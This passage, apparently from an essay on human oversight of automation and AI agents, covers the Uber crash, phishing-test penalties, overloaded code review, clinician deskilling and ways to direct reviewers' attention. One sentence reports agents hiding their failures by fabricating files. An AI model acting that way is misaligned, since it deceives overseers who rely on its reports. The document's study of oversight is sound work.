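The investigators named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. They concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. They also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and failure to address their tendency to relax as they came to trust the automation. The company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one some months before the crash. It could check on operators using recordings from a camera inside the car, but rarely did. The investigators also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing and counted Herzberg's decision to cross where she did as a factor.

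Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber reached a private settlement with members of Herzberg's family.

This case only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because the operator had one main task and was not doing it. Still, Uber had asked her to watch for rare failures over long, uneventful drives, which people do badly. Uber also decided how many operators to put in the car and how to check the recordings. Two operators might have kept each other alert, and regular checks might have revealed the problem before anyone died. Criminal law is better suited to one person's inattention than to a series of choices by managers,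 so only the operator faced criminal charges.

### Punishing employees who fail phishing tests

Employers can shift blame in a similar way when they discipline staff who click on simulated phishing emails. Sanctions might make people more careful. In the Swiss trial by Lain, Jost and colleagues, fewer employees failed again after an email threatened them with compulsory training, though the email may have worked only as a reminder. Compulsory training is also a much milder penalty than losing pay or a job.

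Harsher penalties would often punish bad luck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer disciplines anyone who clicks on at least three of its 12 monthly phishing tests. An employee with an independent 10% chance of clicking on each test has an 11% chance of being disciplined within a year. If the security team writes harder emails and the chance of clicking rises to 20%, the risk of discipline rises to 44%. With easy emails and a 2% chance of clicking, the risk is under 0.2%. The employee is equally careful in all three cases. At UC San Diego Health, click rates varied even more between emails than the 2% to 20% in this example.

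Fear of punishment may discourage people from admitting a mistake. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises employers to make it easy for staff to report phishing, including emails they have already clicked on. A report within minutes of the click gives the security team a chance to reset the password, but an employee who expects a disciplinary hearing has a reason to say nothing and hope the email was harmless.

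## Human oversight of more capable AI systems

A law can make someone responsible for checking an AI system, but it can't give them the time to read the system's work or the knowledge to judge it. Supervisors may have less of both as systems do more, because agents produce more than people can read, the agents' remaining mistakes become rarer and harder to recognise, and supervisors get less practice at the work.

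### More work than people can read

When a programmer proposes a change to a product's code, a colleague normally reviews it before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a software company where AI came to write most of the code. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer completed. The average developer proposed 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written.

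The company's number of changes tripled, but its pool of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many changes to check. The table shows how review changed.

| Share of proposed changes that received | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
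| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that reviewers commented on roughly two thirds more changes in total, while the number that got no human comment roughly quadrupled. This happened because reviewers had too much to read, not because they especially trusted AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, the AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments.

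Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output grew by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell by 64% on changes with signs of AI use and by 54% on the rest. Comments per line would fall by roughly this much if reviewers wrote about as many comments as before while the amount of code nearly tripled. Cleaner code, or automated reviewers that raise the obvious problems first, could also explain some of the fall.

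Automated review still leaves work for humans, because people check its output. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 89% of developers said they checked whether an AI reviewer's comments were valid. It also found no sign that using AI for review solved the problem of review volume.

### What a stable reversion rate shows

A developer can undo a bad change with another change, called a reversion. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reversions did not rise as a share of all changes. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If human reviewers had been stopping many obvious faults, and nothing had replaced them, reversions should have gone up. The result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

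The reversion rate is much weaker evidence about human review, because it also depends on how many faults there were to catch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the changes reaching human reviewers once had a serious fault, and reviewers caught half of those. Better AI and automated review then cut the faulty share to 6%, but reviewers now catch only one in six of the faulty changes. In both periods, 5% of the changes reviewed bring a fault into the product, although the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 50% to 17%.

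Reversions also reflect only the faults that someone notices and decides to undo. A developer may repair a fault with a new change instead, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes, but they could not tell whether the fixes were for old faults or new ones. Even if the share of changes that are reverted stays steady, the number of reversions grows with the total, and reversions per developer rose by about 40%.

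### Rarer mistakes

If an AI system makes fewer mistakes, a reviewer will probably catch a smaller share of them. The rational reviewer in the earlier example caught 97% of dangerous requests when one request in 100 was dangerous, but only 6% when one in 100,000 was. The number of dangerous requests missed also fell, from about 290 per million requests to about nine. So when mistakes are rare, we should expect less from the reviewer, but that doesn't justify preferring a system that makes more mistakes.

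Making the system ten times safer, from one danger in 100 to one in 1,000, cuts missed dangers only from about 290 per million to 230, because the reviewer relaxes. If people respond to the safer system by giving it ten times as much work, the number missed rises from about 290 to about 2,300.

The remaining mistakes may also be harder to recognise, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first. But people can miss even obvious mistakes. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which pilots erred about 55% of the time when the automation missed a problem or gave a faulty prompt, even though they had the information to catch the error.

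### Work the reviewer cannot judge

On GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science questions, experts with PhDs get about 65% right. According to the World Economic Forum, the best AI system scored 39% in late 2023 and about 94% in 2026. Suppose an expert reviews the 2026 system's answers by working out their own, and the two make mistakes independently. An expert who overruled the system at every disagreement would correct about four mistakes and introduce about 33 per 100 questions.

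An expert can sometimes check a stronger system's work, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who couldn't have written a program can run it and see whether it does what they wanted. But such tests have limits. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct once it passed its tests, and other research in which agents hid their failures by fabricating files. Long reports and designs often have no single right answer to compare them with.

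Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. The code-review figures fit that view, since most of the changes were ordinary software that reviewers could have understood with enough time. Some people at AI companies have already largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." If people stop reading because there is too much code, they may also lose the ability to understand it.

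### Losing the skill to supervise

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who mostly watches. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one" (quoted in Inner Airmanship, *Isn't it ironic, don't you think*, 2018). The operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal running. Mitchell and colleagues apply the argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

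The best-known recent measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced software to mark possible growths on the screen, which doctors then used on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without the software, 795 from the three months before it was introduced and 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

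The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience was not the cause. But the study was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI, and the later patients were slightly younger. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of later patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before. That difference could be due to chance, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

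"Deskilling" may also be the wrong word. Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to the software. By the same reasoning, they were unlikely to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less focused and motivated without it. That would still harm patients, but it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

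A Norwegian trial found no such harm. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using similar software. The researchers counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
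|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the software but did not clearly keep the gain. Pedersen and colleagues note that they tested doctors who had stopped using the software, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A temporary lapse in attention could therefore explain both results. The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a modest loss, since its estimate for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp.

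A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found no decline in unaided detection, although doctors may improve over three years for other reasons. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. Bainbridge's argument remains plausible, but the medical evidence for it is limited and mixed.

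The danger may be greater for beginners, because those who always delegate may never acquire the skills that an experienced reviewer can keep through practice. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI ended up worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults, and they were not significantly faster on average.

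### Ordinary users and trained overseers

Most of the evidence on how people approve agents' commands concerns ordinary users. This includes the experiment in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Checking commands interrupts these users' real task. A trained overseer could check commands as their main job, with better tools, enough time for each case and the authority to refuse without penalty.

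These advantages help only if an organisation provides all of them. The reviewers at the company that He and colleagues studied were professional programmers who could reject a change, but they didn't get more time as their workload doubled. Training also can't stop people from missing things that rarely appear. Trained airport screeners still missed about a fifth of smuggled test items. Trained overseers might succeed where ordinary users did poorly, but an employer can't assume that they will.

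Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people at AI companies understand the work they are responsible for. In a "comprehension audit", independent experts would choose a piece of research or software and question its human contributors for up to about 90 minutes, at short notice. The contributors could use AI to find and display material but not to answer the questions. If they could not explain the important parts, the company would have to pause releases that depended on the work until they could. The audit would not count against anyone in performance reviews.

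The company would need to audit only a sample of projects. If a quarter of all projects were not understood by their contributors, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If the share were 5%, the same chance would require 90 audits. No company has tried this, so its costs and benefits are unknown. The audits would also measure understanding rather than how often people catch faults, and someone who can explain a system well may still miss a rare fault in it.

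### Where to use human attention

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to treat the overseer's mental limits as a design requirement as important as the agent's abilities. They argue that poor oversight can make later systems worse. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions, including approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident, simplified summaries, which make the next approval even less careful. This feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues do not measure it. They also reject the idea that users will adapt to agents as users did to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while the work continues.

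In its response to a consultation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Singapore's government framework for AI agents similarly recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual, or that cross a boundary the user has set. The reason is that nobody can carefully approve every step of a long task.

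Selecting which actions a person reviews can help a great deal if it works well. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them dangerous, and a filter passes 10,000 to a person, including 90 of the dangerous ones. About one in 110 of the actions the person reviews is then dangerous, compared with one in 10,000 without the filter. The rational reviewer in the earlier example would catch 97% of the dangerous actions they see instead of 34%, and so would stop about 87 instead of 34. This assumes the selected cases are no harder to judge than the rest, which is doubtful. The design also depends on the filter's accuracy, because the person never sees the ten dangerous actions it treats as routine.

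An organisation could relax its requirements as an agent proves reliable, but this may take longer than people expect. It would need about 30,000 independent actions without a serious error to be 95% confident that such errors occur in fewer than one action in 10,000. It would also need a dependable way to detect these errors, because a clean record might otherwise only reflect a lack of checking.

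Some developers give routine approval to automatic reviewers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their coding agents. Their strongest reason is that Anthropic's reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, describes a future in which hundreds or thousands of agents run at once while "you steer by intent and monitor by exception". Bodkin and colleagues object that AI review can't replace human understanding without proof that it is adequate. This objection is serious when companies use AI to build more powerful AI, because a shared blind spot could pass into the next system. But it makes little sense to require a person's approval for a command that deletes temporary files just because the automatic reviewer is imperfect, if the person is a worse reviewer.

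### Catching errors and holding authority

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they often concern different roles for the human. Mitchell and colleagues trace the idea of a "human in the loop" to several fields, including aviation, where the person was there to prevent unintended harm, and the debate over autonomous weapons, where the person was there to authorise consequential actions. The first role requires noticing that something is wrong. In the second, the person decides what the system is for, can stop it, and answers for those decisions.

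Even if people are bad at catching an AI system's errors, it doesn't follow that they should stop deciding what it may do. A patient who couldn't spot a surgeon's mistake can still refuse an operation, because it is the patient's body. Similarly, a business owner who can't find a fault in an agent's code still has the right to decide whether the agent may spend the company's money or write to its customers. Often there is no error to detect until someone has made such a decision.

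A better AI system could weaken the case for relying on people to detect errors, but not the case for their right to decide. Even if it predicted people's wishes accurately, that would not give it the right to make their decisions. *The ironies of human factors (2025)*, a response to Bainbridge, adds a practical reason to keep people involved. It argues that few safety measures would work without people who can adapt, although designers tend to treat the variability of human performance as a liability.

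Authority still requires the person to know what they are deciding. A patient who doesn't know what an operation is for has not really consented to it. Similarly, an AI agent has to give the person a truthful account of the likely consequences and the alternatives, in terms they understand, though they don't have to understand every line of code. Bodkin and colleagues write that approval "without comprehension is meaningless", which is right if the person is supposed to vouch for the code, but too strong if they are only deciding whether the project should go ahead.

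The person's power to stop the system also has to work in practice. The system must pause before irreversible actions and obey the person, who must be able to refuse without penalty. The World Economic Forum's article points out that a rule can guarantee the chance to intervene but not that the person will know when to do so. Their authority therefore depends on problems being detected, either by them or through automatic monitors, independent audits and complaints from the people affected. If they rely on those sources, they need to know how often the sources miss something and have the power to demand better ones.

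Finally, people should answer for what they could actually control. It is fair to hold someone responsible for letting an agent work on a live database and for skipping the backups. If the company also blames them for a hidden fault that no reviewer could have found, it is using them as a moral crumple zone. Fair accountability can improve checking. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. But feeling accountable doesn't give a reviewer more time or make a misleading prompt clearer.
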